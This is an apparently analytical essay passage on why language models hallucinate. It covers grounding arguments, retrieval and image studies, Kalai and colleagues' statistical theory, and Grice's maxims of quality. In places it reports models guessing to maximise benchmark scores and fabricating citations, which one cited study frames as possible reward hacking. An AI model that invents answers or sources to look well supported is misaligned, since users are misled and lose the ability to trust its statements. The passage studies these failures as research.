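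Their framework is more useful for errors that come from missing contact with the user. Two people in different situations may type the same prompt $c$. Since the model receives only the prompt, its answer is safe for both of them only if every claim in it belongs to the intersection

$$\bigcap_{h\,:\,p(h)=c} P_{\text{human}}(h)$$

where $p(h)$ is the prompt that a person in situation $h$ types. Suppose Ardle Bay has an old library and a new one, and two residents ask "When did the library open?" with different buildings in mind. No single year is right for both. Here a lack of common ground really does lead to a wrong answer, as *AI and World Models* would predict, but the model could fix it by asking which building the person means.

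### Propositions as the bearers of truth

Mácha gives the most developed recent argument that the design of language models keeps them from being truthful. Truth and falsity belong to propositions, which are what whole sentences claim, such as that the library opened in 1931. He argues that language models represent meaning at the level of tokens and have no representation of propositions to mark as true or false, so truth cannot constrain what they write. He calls this the truth representation problem. He distinguishes it from the truth source problem, which is that training text and prompts don't reliably show which statements are true. Solving one would not solve the other. For example, a model trained only on true sentences might still recombine them into false ones.

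Mácha's best evidence comes from attempts to correct single facts. In a 2021 experiment, De Cao and colleagues altered a model that had completed "The capital of Namibia is" with "Namibia", so that it gave "Windhoek" instead. Afterwards the model assigned a lower probability to "Moscow" as the capital of Russia. Many facts in a language model share the same parameters, so changing one can affect others, whereas a database entry for Namibia can be changed without touching the one for Russia. Mácha wants future models to have a separate vector for each basic proposition, though he concedes that this would require far more vectors than the roughly 50,000 tokens in a typical vocabulary.

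The experiment shows that models store facts in an entangled way, but it doesn't show that they have no representation of propositions. Mácha allows that current models represent basic propositions, each spread over a vast number of vectors, which is a weaker claim than the one in his title. His argument, which he describes as conceptual, cannot settle whether a model's internal states separate true statements from false ones, because that is a question for experiments.

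He does reject missing reference as the explanation, because a model could still combine properly grounded words into a false sentence.

### A program that never guesses

All these versions of the argument assume that the system will answer even when it has no basis for an answer. In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues describe a simple program that doesn't do this. It uses a database of questions and answers to look up facts such as the chemical symbol for gold, and a calculator for sums such as "3+8". It replies "I don't know" to any question that neither can answer.

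If the entries are correct, this program never says anything false. It has no senses and no body, and hardly anyone would say that it understands what gold is. So a system can lack almost every kind of contact with the world and still not hallucinate. The program also poses a problem for Mácha's view that representing truth is necessary for avoiding hallucination. He could answer that a database gives each fact its own place, as he recommends. But a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would also avoid falsehoods, and it would represent no facts.

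One natural objection is that somebody had to check the entries, which gives the program a link to the world through its builder. That is true, but if evidence gathered by other people is enough, a language model can also get it from the people who wrote its training text. A second objection is that the program is nearly useless. Its designers made it reliable by giving up almost every question that people want to ask, whereas people use chatbots because they will try to answer anything. The program is a counterexample to the claim that systems without senses *must* say false things, but it does not show how to build a reliable system that also answers a wide range of questions.

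References to books and articles have been a prominent source of hallucinations, even though publications tend to appear many times in the training text, on personal web pages, in CVs and in other articles. The *Nature* paper by Kalai and colleagues notes that a database of titles compiled from that same text would be more reliable than a neural network. Both systems would have exactly the same contact with the world, so any difference in their errors must come from how they store information and what they do when they find no match.

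People have senses and bodies, but they also often make things up. Students bluff in written exams, as Kalai and colleagues point out, and some patients with memory damage describe events that never happened and sincerely believe their accounts. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) argues that any intelligent system in an open-ended world has to generalise from the cases it has met to cases it has not, and that some of those generalisations will be false. If so, even a robot that had explored the world for years would make mistakes.

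OpenAI's post on the work of Kalai and colleagues nevertheless says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. The two positions are closer than they sound, because abstention depends on the system detecting when an answer is poorly supported, and a false generalisation may show no sign of being wrong.

Some errors are not caused by missing evidence. When DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", the whole word was in the prompt. DeepSeek-R1, a later model from the same company, got the right answer by spelling the word out letter by letter, without needing more information about the world. Kalai and colleagues attribute the difference partly to tokens, since a model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" rather than as individual letters.

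### Adding sources

If missing evidence causes false statements, as the grounding argument holds, then giving a chatbot evidence should reduce them. Mácha, however, concludes that models which look things up before answering are "ineffective at dealing with hallucinations", because looking things up does not change how they represent truth.

Older results already counted against such a strong claim. In *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, Shuster and colleagues (2021) had dialogue models retrieve passages from Wikipedia. In human evaluations, this cut the number of hallucinated replies by more than 60%. The models were tiny by current standards, so the figure is mainly of historical interest, but Kalai and colleagues cite several other studies that point in the same direction.

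Legal research is a harder test, because the sources are long and a wrong citation can damage a case. In 2024 tests reported in *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues (2025) put just over 200 legal questions to commercial tools that search legal databases before answering. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%, and GPT-4, without a legal database, on about 43%. The products may differ from GPT-4 in more than retrieval, so the gap cannot be attributed to retrieval alone. Still, the results are consistent with sources reducing hallucination without eliminating it.

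Some of the errors show why. One tool found a real but outdated source and answered a question about abortion law with a legal standard that the US Supreme Court had since overruled. Another tool accepted a user's false assumption that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented in *Obergefell*, the same-sex marriage case. She had joined the majority, and the tool could have corrected the user just by reading the decision.

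It helps to separate finding a source from using it properly. Let $r$ be the chance that a search finds a passage with the answer, $u$ the chance that the model then uses the passage correctly, and $g$ the chance that it gives a false answer when the search finds nothing useful. If the passages are accurate and every misused passage leads to a false answer, then

$$\text{share of false answers} = r(1-u) + (1-r)\,g$$

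Suppose, for illustration, that $r = 0.8$, $u = 0.9$ and $g = 0.6$. The model then gives false answers to 20% of questions, 8% because it misuses a passage and 12% because the search fails. If the model never misused a passage, the total would fall to 12%. If it instead abstained more often after a failed search, so that $g$ fell to 0.1, the total would fall to 10%.

Better search engines raise $r$, but they can't raise it to 1, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests keep $g$ high. A test that gives no credit for "I don't know" rewards guessing whenever the search fails, however good the search engine is.

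Errors in using a source are easiest to see when the tester supplies it. Marcus cites a study that gave various models 60 questions about CNN articles, along with the relevant articles. The models hallucinated at rates between 15% and 60%. A failed search can't explain these errors, since the models already had the articles. Marcus's account is second-hand and gives few details about the questions, so the exact range deserves some caution.

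### Images

Liu and colleagues note that when a question is about a picture, the picture can determine whether an answer is true. A model that takes in images therefore has the kind of evidence Harnad would have welcomed. Quadri predicts that images won't solve the problem, because a model can use correlations to match pictures to words without having handled the things they show.

An early test supports his prediction, if not his explanation. Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked models whether a photograph contained a given object. InstructBLIP, one of the better models they tested, got nearly 90% right when the absent objects were chosen at random, but less than 75% when they were things that often appear alongside the objects in the photograph, as a fork does with a dining table.

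*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness in much stronger models. The researchers asked models counting questions about altered pictures of familiar things, such as the three-stripe Adidas logo with a fourth stripe added. Leading models of the time averaged about 17% accuracy. Telling them to double-check their answers, or to rely only on the image, raised this by only about two percentage points.

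In both studies the model received the evidence but answered as if the scene were typical. This is the gap between plausibility and truth from the fourth premise, and it remained even though the first premise was no longer true. Giving the model a body would not obviously help, since a robot with the same tendency could walk up to the four-stripe logo and still report three stripes. These results date from 2023 and 2025 and are little guide to how often current models make such mistakes, but they show that a system can be given visual evidence and still describe the typical case instead.

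### Running code

Code offers a different kind of grounding, because a computer can run it and return a result. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models write a program, look at how it performed and revise it. This raised accuracy by up to 12% on tasks that came with unit tests, which check whether a program gives the right output. On a database task without such tests, where the models could only explain and reconsider their code, the gain was 2–3%. The tasks differed in other ways too, so the comparison only suggests that the tests helped. The study also measured whether programs worked, rather than whether statements were true.

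A test result has an advantage over a web page or a photograph because it directly evaluates what the model has just written. With a web page, the model has to find, read and apply the evidence, and it can go wrong at each step. Running a test comes much closer to checking a statement against the world, which, according to the second premise, is impossible for a system with only text. The result usually also reaches the model as text, in an error message, but it is useful because it depends on what the program actually did.

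Only some kinds of claim can be tested this way. The sentence "The library opened in 1931", for example, cannot be run like code to see whether it produces an error. Tests can also miss faults, and a model may misreport a test result, just as it may misread a page.

### Fewer errors without new evidence

If language models made false statements only because they lack contact with the world, a change that added no contact should make little difference. Kalai and colleagues tested such a change in February 2026. They had a model answer each of the 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, then asked the same model whether the two answers agreed. If they did, the procedure returned the first answer. Otherwise, it returned "I don't know". The agreement check used only the model's own answers.

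The error rates can be calculated from the published scores. For GPT-5, wrong answers fell from about 44% of all questions to about 14%, while correct answers fell from 49% to 42%. For Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9% and correct ones from 71% to 61%. Each model lost some correct answers because it had answered those questions inconsistently. But GPT-5 eliminated more than two-thirds of its wrong answers without learning anything new about the world, just by withholding answers it would not repeat.

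## Why text predictors guess: the statistical account

GPT-5 could have avoided more than two-thirds of its wrong answers on SimpleQA by withholding answers it would not give again if asked the same question, but by default it gave them. Kalai and colleagues explain this guessing in two stages. Pretraining produces a model that makes false statements about facts that follow no pattern, even if all its training text was true. Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the tests developers use to compare models give no credit for that answer. Unlike the grounding argument, this explanation does not depend on whether the model's words connect to the world.

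The first stage builds on an earlier theorem by Kalai and Vempala (2024). In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, they point out that predicting text is different from stating truths. They give the example of a sentence saying that a named woman ate a tuna sandwich at a particular place last Tuesday. A phone keyboard should suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but a program that generates whole sentences like this one will nearly always write false ones, because most possible combinations of person, meal, place and day never happened.

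### Writing an answer and recognising one

A model trained on true text could avoid writing anything false by copying out a random training document each time, or by answering everything with "I don't know", but neither strategy predicts new text well. Kalai and colleagues therefore set out to show that a model which does predict well must make errors, by comparing writing with the easier task of judging whether a given text is correct.

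Let $\mathcal{X}$ be a finite set of plausible texts, which divides into valid texts $\mathcal{V}$ and errors $\mathcal{E}$. The bars in $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ mean the number of texts in each. The training text comes from a distribution $p$ that contains no errors, so $p(\mathcal{E}) = 0$. The model has its own distribution $\hat{p}$, and its error rate is the probability that it writes an error:

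$$\text{err} = \hat{p}(\mathcal{E})$$

The marking task is called "is-it-valid". Half of the texts to be marked come from $p$ and are valid, and the other half are errors drawn uniformly at random from $\mathcal{E}$. Any language model can do the marking. It accepts a text $x$ as valid if $\hat{p}(x) > 1/|\mathcal{E}|$ and otherwise rejects it. The share of texts it marks wrongly is $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$. The main theorem connects the two error rates:

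$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\delta = |\hat{p}(\mathcal{T}) - p(\mathcal{T})|$, where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of texts that the model accepts. So $\delta$ is the gap between how often the model generates such texts and how often they occur in the training distribution.

The proof treats the errors the model accepts separately from the valid texts it rejects. Each error makes up $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the marking task. The model writes each error it accepts with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so accepted errors add at least twice as much to $\text{err}$ as to $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$.

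Suppose that a share $m$ of the training distribution consists of valid texts that the model rejects. These add $m/2$ to $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$. By the definition of $\delta$, the model must give rejected texts a total probability of at least $m - \delta$. Valid texts among these account for at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of that total, because there are at most $|\mathcal{V}|$ of them and the model gives each a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so the rest goes to errors.

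A single birthday shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose the only plausible texts are the 365 statements that could give one woman's birthday, and the sample of text that the model learned from happened not to include hers. The model has no reason to prefer any date, so it gives each a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects all of them. It is right about the 364 wrong dates but wrong about the true one, which makes up half of the marking task, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} = 1/2$. The model accepts nothing, so $\delta = 0$. The theorem then gives

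$$\text{err} \ge 2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{364} - 0 \approx 99.73\%$$

The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also about 99.73%.

If the model always wrote "I don't know" instead, and this counted as valid, it would make no errors. The theorem would still hold, because $\delta$ would be 1 for a model that always writes a text that never occurs in the training distribution. A model can therefore avoid the errors that the bound otherwise implies only by letting $\delta$ grow.

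### Why δ is small after pretraining

The quantity $\delta$ measures a weak form of miscalibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. A small $\delta$ requires such agreement at only one threshold. Even an uninformative model that gives every text the same probability has $\delta = 0$.

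Pretraining pushes $\delta$ down because of the quantity it minimises, the cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{p}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[-\log \hat{p}(x)\right]$$

The loss is the average penalty for giving a low probability to text that actually occurs. Kalai and colleagues show that if the probability of every text in $\mathcal{T}$ is multiplied by a factor $s$, and all the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1, $\delta$ equals the size of the loss's slope at $s = 1$. If $\delta$ is not zero, a small change in $s$ would lower the loss, so the model could still be easily improved. This is an argument about where training should end up, not a measurement of a large model, but a developer could measure $\delta$ by comparing how often training texts and the model's own outputs exceed the threshold.

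Calibration is normally desirable, but it can lead to false statements because it is a property of a model's probabilities, not of the sentences it writes. A model may correctly give each of 365 dates an equal chance of being someone's birthday, but it then has to write one date, and the sentence "Her birthday is 7 March" doesn't show that uncertainty. The argument also requires calibration about facts rather than single words. Kalai and Vempala note that old models that predicted each word from the previous two were well calibrated word by word but mostly wrote gibberish.

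The standard evidence on calibration is a pair of charts OpenAI published in 2023, comparing the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to answers with its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The two matched closely before reinforcement learning and less well afterwards. Kalai and Vempala take this to fit their theory, in which post-training reduces hallucination but worsens calibration. They add that calibration over the options A to D differs from calibration over facts in free text, so the charts support the theory only indirectly.

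### Facts that appear once

Computing the general bound requires knowing $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$. Kalai and colleagues can estimate it by counting when the facts follow no pattern. They assume that each question $c$ has one correct answer, chosen uniformly at random from a list, and that "I don't know" is also valid. The training data consist of $N$ examples, each a question with a correct answer or an abstention. A question is a singleton if it appears with an answer exactly once in the training data, and the singleton rate $\text{sr}$ is the number of singletons divided by $N$.

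A model could memorise the singletons, but their share of the training examples indicates how much it has not seen. If 20 of a birdwatcher's first 100 sightings were of species she saw only once, she should expect roughly one in five of her next sightings to be of a species new to her. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Likewise, if a fifth of the training examples give a person's birthday that appears nowhere else, about a fifth of future birthday questions will be about people whose birthdays the model never saw.

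For those people, the model can only guess. The proof in the supplement by Kalai and colleagues uses a neat trick here. Because the answer to an unseen question had no effect on training, one can imagine that the world picks the answer after training has ended. No classifier can then do better than chance on average. If every question has at least $K$ possible wrong answers, then with a probability of at least 99% the error rate satisfies

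$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{K} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

For birthdays, take a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates per person and a billion training examples. The term $2/364$ is about 0.0055, and the term with $N$ is about 0.0050, so

$$\text{err} \ge 0.2 - 0.0055 - 0.0050 - \delta \approx 0.189 - \delta$$

A calibrated model must therefore give a wrong date about 19% of the time, but it need not do much worse. The supplement describes a model that memorises every answer it has seen. On unseen questions, it abstains at the rate found in the training distribution and otherwise guesses at random. With the same numbers, its error rate is at most about 20%.

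The correction for $N$ matters for smaller collections. With a million examples, the lower bound drops to about 0.08, and with ten thousand it is negative and therefore uninformative.

The training text repeats the capitals of countries many times, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the theorem sets no minimum error rate for them. A model may still get capitals wrong, but not for this statistical reason. The same applies to Einstein's birthday. A date that appears only in one obituary is a singleton, like the obscure birthdays, and so is the opening of the Ardle Bay library if only one set of council minutes records it.

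More training text would not necessarily help because, as Kalai and Vempala point out, the share of items that occur exactly once stays roughly constant as many large collections grow. Developers also remove duplicate documents from training data, which could leave some repeated facts appearing only once.

The singleton bound does not cover errors that arise because a model is badly suited to its task. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts each word from the previous two and has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". The correct endings are "her mind" and "his mind", but the model makes the same prediction for both because the previous two words are always "out of". It must therefore be wrong at least half the time, however often both sentences appear in its training data. Fabricated references to well-publicised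 articles are probably also errors of this kind, since the singleton rate for such articles should be low.

The bound assumes that each answer can be written in only one way, that the training data contain no mistakes, and that users ask about each person as often as that person appears in the training data. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these assumptions fail. The bound also assumes that facts have no pattern, which could lead it to overestimate errors, because real facts often come with clues that help a model guess better than chance. For example, a first name hints at a decade of birth.

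### Tests on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in models small enough to control completely. They first used models that choose each item based only on the one before it, and trained them on facts about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They varied the share of facts that appeared exactly once by changing how often facts repeated. As this share rose from 0% to 100%, false statements rose from about 0% to about 50% of the models' output. A perfectly calibrated model would have generated more false statements at the top end, but these models became less calibrated as the share rose, which lowers the minimum rate of false statements that the theorem requires.

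Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small transformers on 10,000 invented biographies, and again found fewer hallucinations when fewer facts appeared only once. To make calibration worse on purpose, they also repeated 5% of the training examples ten times towards the end of training the smallest model, T5-small. The hallucination rate, measured as a share of generated statements, fell by roughly 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. They think the repetition made the model overconfident about some facts, so that it drew less often from the uncertain ones.

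This supports the theory's most surprising implication, that worse calibration can mean fewer false statements, but it does not yet provide a reliable way to reduce them in chatbots. In the two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination, and early repetition reduced it by only 8–10%. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may favour the repeated facts when it writes freely. All the models were tiny by current standards. The paper's listed reviewers, "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", have the same initials and affiliations as the theorem's two authors.

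### Why guessing survives post-training

Even so, a finished chatbot does not have to guess, because post-training can abandon calibration and teach a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to do much of this, since they choose among models, data and methods partly by their scores on well-known tests. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

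Under that rule, a model that is 30% confident in its best answer has an expected score of 0.3 points if it guesses and 0 if it abstains. Guessing has the higher expected score even when the chance of being right is 1%. The paper proves that abstaining is never the best choice under this rule, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points, a guess that is right with probability $q$ has an expected score of

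$$q - (1-q)L$$

With $L = 3$, the guess at 30% confidence scores $0.3 - 0.7 \times 3 = -1.8$ on average, so the model should abstain. Guessing pays only if $q$ is above the threshold $t = L/(1+L)$. To make a model abstain below a chosen threshold $t$, a test should therefore set the penalty at

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

| Threshold $t$ | Penalty $L$ for a wrong answer | Expected score of a guess at 30% confidence | Expected score of a guess at 80% confidence |
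|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues lists a penalty of 2 for a wrong answer at a confidence threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3, the value used in the *Nature* paper. Exam boards have long known that guessing can raise scores. Some Indian entrance exams deduct marks for wrong answers, and the American SAT used to.

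Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The exception, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, an unhelpful reply may get 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply containing hallucinations may get 5 or 6.

Accuracy can favour the less reliable of two models, as it did in the SimpleQA figures that OpenAI published in 2025. The same happened in the run for the *Nature* paper, where GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly, while o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. If each correct answer earned one point and each error lost one, GPT-5-mini would score about −5 per hundred questions and o4-mini about −56. Kalai and colleagues then told both models that only correct answers counted and that they should guess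 if unsure. GPT-5-mini then answered 21.8% correctly and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's accuracy was lower in the ordinary test because it declined to answer more often, not because it lacked knowledge.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Penalties for errors are an old idea. Kalai and colleagues add that the penalty should be stated in the test question, which they call an open rubric. They argue that the right amount of caution depends on the situation. For example, a made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. If the penalty is hidden, a model has to guess how cautious to be, and a model tuned for one penalty will do badly under another. Stating the penalty lets the same model do well under all of them.

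They tried this on four models in their February 2026 SimpleQA experiment. The table gives the average score per question, first without and then with the consistency check, which makes a model abstain when its two answers disagree.

| Model | No penalty, not stated | Penalty of 1, not stated | No penalty, stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
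| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the check lowered every model's score. A developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it, even though it removed many wrong answers. When the questions stated how answers would be scored, the check raised every score, with or without a penalty.

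The improvement without a penalty is less impressive than it looks, because the procedure was different. The models were instructed never to abstain, so instead of using the check to withhold an answer, the model picked the better of its two answers. A method that always answers will do better on accuracy than one that sometimes abstains. The comparison does illustrate the purpose of an open rubric, which is to let the system know which of the two methods to use.

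The table also shows that the check improves scores under a penalty even when the model is not told about the penalty. With a penalty of 1, the check raised GPT-5's score by 0.23 points when the penalty was hidden but by only 0.12 when it was stated, because stating the penalty had already raised the score from 0.05 to 0.18 without the check. Claude Opus 4.5 adjusted in the opposite direction. It abstained on about a third of the questions by default, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was instructed to guess.

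The models did not adjust enough. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to everything. However, Kalai and colleagues report that a higher threshold made the models abstain more in all cases but one.

The experiment shows which methods a scoring rule would reward, but not that changing the rule would make developers release more honest models, since nobody trained a model under the new rule. Kalai and colleagues used default settings and do not present the results as a controlled comparison between models. They also concede that real users rarely state how confident they want a chatbot to be, and that a choice between correct, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess 1931".

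### Whether incentives are the cause

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the incentive explanation. They argue that a transformer has no internal way to withhold a continuation, so it makes no sense to say that it chose to guess. In their view, its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is, not knowledge. Rewards might train it to write "I don't know", but this would be just another pattern of words, and the model would have no basis for using it in one case rather than another.

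The GPT-5-mini results are evidence against their claim that the model has no basis for using "I don't know", though they are right that the phrase is a string of tokens like any other. By default, the model answered 36.8% of the questions and got 43% of those right. When told to guess, it answered almost all of them, but the share of all questions it got right rose by only 5.8 percentage points. If its other answers stayed about the same, it got only about 9% of the extra questions right. So it had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong, which required some signal of its own reliability.

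Ackermann and Emanuilov also attack the theory, which they attribute to OpenAI, that hallucination results mainly from bad evaluation incentives. In the full account by Kalai and colleagues, hallucinations originate in pretraining on facts that the data barely cover, and incentives explain why they persist. Ackermann and Emanuilov also think that models invent things where training data are sparse, so the two sides largely agree on this point.

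Their preferred remedy is a "Licensing Oracle", an outside program that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and makes the model abstain if the claim fails. In their experiments it prevented all false answers. This is good evidence that outside checking works where someone has built a suitable store, but it does not establish their stronger conclusion that nothing else can eliminate hallucination, or show how far other methods can reduce it.

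According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), basic limits and flawed data guarantee some hallucination, and scoring that rewards guessing then amplifies it. The paper adds that this effect is stronger when another language model does the grading and prefers long, confident answers.

The best recent experiment on whether rewards have this effect is inconclusive. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked twelve versions of open-weights models, taken from before and after various stages of post-training, 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Citation fabrication rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after. Asking for citations made post-trained models fabricate far more, but the three original base models fabricated less. A control prompt that asked only for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length alone does not explain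 the result.

One would expect these findings if training had rewarded answers that look well sourced. Naboulsi also built a simple model that scored outputs using only surface features of their citations, without checking whether the sources existed. It scored the post-trained output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output had more citations.

But the study had also preregistered a more specific prediction, that post-training would raise fabrication most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and this did not happen. The experiment also did not change the rewards during training. Post-trained models follow instructions better, which could itself raise fabrication, since a model that tries to supply citations on request will invent some when it has learned no real ones. Naboulsi's verdict on reward as the cause is "possibly, but not proven". The same is true of the wider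 claim about benchmarks, because their scoring rules clearly favour guessing, but it is still unknown how much of the guessing in released chatbots they cause.

### Inevitability, abstention and breadth

Several writers have argued that language models can never stop hallucinating. In one sense this is trivially true because, as Kalai and Vempala point out, a model that gives every possible text some probability above zero will sometimes write a false one. But if the probability of writing a false text is tiny, hallucinations will be too rare to matter, so users need to know the rate.

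The best-known argument that hallucination is inevitable comes from Xu and colleagues (2024), who use the theory of computation. Roughly, no single program can learn every function that a computer could compute, so a model that tries to answer every question will get some wrong. This result applies to systems that must answer. In a 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking a model to decrypt a securely encrypted message. No model can do this in a reasonable time, but "I don't know" is a valid reply. They therefore conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained. Even a base model has to hallucinate only if it is calibrated.

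Despite its title, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* takes the same position and warns against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. But abstaining has drawbacks, and the practical question is how much a model must give up to avoid errors.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis and colleagues (2025), both cited in the preprint, prove that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples will either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. A model can therefore avoid errors by keeping to a narrow range of safe statements, but it will then leave out many true ones. The program with a database and a calculator is an extreme case of this. Miao and Kearns's repeated training examples may also reduce errors partly in this way, by making a model keep to the facts it has seen most often.

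These proofs do not determine how many correct answers an actual chatbot must lose to avoid errors. The consistency check removed far more of GPT-5's wrong answers than of its correct ones, and a model that could recognise its own errors perfectly would lose no correct answers by abstaining.

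## Truthfulness: Grice's maxims of quality, lying and bullshit

Someone who only partly knows the answer to a question can give a vaguer answer that they can support, instead of guessing or saying "I don't know". The philosopher Paul Grice explained why people do this in *Logic and Conversation* (1975), which began as a lecture at Harvard in 1967. Under his rules, whether an answer is acceptable depends partly on the speaker's evidence for it, so a lucky guess can break the same rule as a wrong one.

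### The cooperative principle

People in a conversation usually share some purpose, even in casual chat, and expect each other's remarks to serve it. Grice's cooperative principle makes this expectation a rule that speakers should contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. Grice divides the more specific rules, which he calls maxims, into four groups, and compares each group with what people expect from someone helping them with a practical task.

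| Group | Maxims | Grice's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Give as much information as the conversation requires, and no more | When a mechanic needs four screws, the helper hands over four, not two or six |
| Quality | Try to say what is true: say nothing you believe to be false, and nothing for which you lack adequate evidence | When a cook needs sugar for a cake, the helper does not hand over salt |
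| Relation | Be relevant | While the cook is mixing the cake, the helper does not hand over a good book |
| Manner | Be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid ambiguity | The helper makes it plain what they are doing and gets on with it |

Speakers may quietly break a maxim and mislead the listener, or openly decline to cooperate ("my lips are sealed"). They may also break a maxim so obviously that the listener looks for another meaning. A man whose friend has just betrayed him might call that friend "a fine friend", and nobody would take him literally. Grice used the maxims mainly to explain such implicatures, the meanings speakers convey beyond their literal words.

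Grice thought people follow the maxims partly out of habit, and remarked that telling the truth is much easier than inventing lies. Telling the truth is no easier for a language model, which does the same computation whether it writes "1928" or "1931". He also suggested, less confidently, that anyone who wants to give or receive information has reason to talk only if speakers generally follow the maxims. This applies to chatbots, at least from the user's side, because asking for a date is of little use if the answer may be unfounded.

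### Somewhere in the South of France

In Grice's best-known example of two maxims clashing, two people are planning a holiday in France. One wants to visit a friend if it doesn't make the journey much longer, and asks where the friend lives. The other replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." The speaker knows this is too vague for planning a route, and so less informative than the conversation requires. But naming a town would mean saying something without adequate evidence. The listener can infer that the speaker doesn't know which town the friend lives in.

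In *De-Maxim-izing Quality*, the linguist Christine Gunlogson imagines that Alice asks Bob where Corinne lives. Bob knows only that she lives somewhere in the south of France, but he answers "In Cannes." His answer is clear, relevant and as exact as Alice needs. Gunlogson argues that it is still uncooperative, even if Corinne does live in Cannes, because Bob does not believe it and has no evidence for it. A chatbot gives an answer like Bob's when it gives "1928" as the opening year of the Ardle Bay library without any information about that library.

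Grice's word "clash" suggests that either maxim might give way. Gunlogson points out that a cooperative speaker never sacrifices quality to be more informative, so quality sets an upper limit on how much a speaker can say. One way to write this is

$$a^* = \arg\max_a I(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(a) \ge t$$

where $I(a)$ is how much the answer $a$ would tell the listener, $P(a)$ is how likely it is to be true given the speaker's evidence, and $t$ is how much support the situation demands. The speaker gives the most informative answer that has enough support.

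In the library example, the model gave the years 1926, 1928, 1931 and 1934 a combined probability of 90%, but none of them more than 26%. If we treat these figures as chances of being true and set $t$ at 0.75, no single year qualifies, but "some time between 1926 and 1934" does. A test with no penalty for wrong answers in effect sets $t$ at 0, which allows any year. The vaguer answer would rest on what the model had learned about other small-town libraries, so a careful speaker would call it an estimate.

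### False information

In 1975, Grice already suspected that the rule against saying what one believes to be false did not belong with the other maxims. A long-winded speaker deserves milder criticism than a dishonest one, and the other maxims seem to apply only once this rule is satisfied. He kept it in the list mostly for convenience. Two decades later, in a passage that Gunlogson quotes, he went further: "False information is not an inferior kind of information; it is just not information."

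Grice's remark counts against grading schemes that give credit for detail even when the detail is wrong. If the library opened in 1931, the answer "1928" should get no credit for being specific. But the remark is too strong if applied to every falsehood. "1930" would also be false, but good enough for someone who only wants to know whether the library is older than their grandmother.

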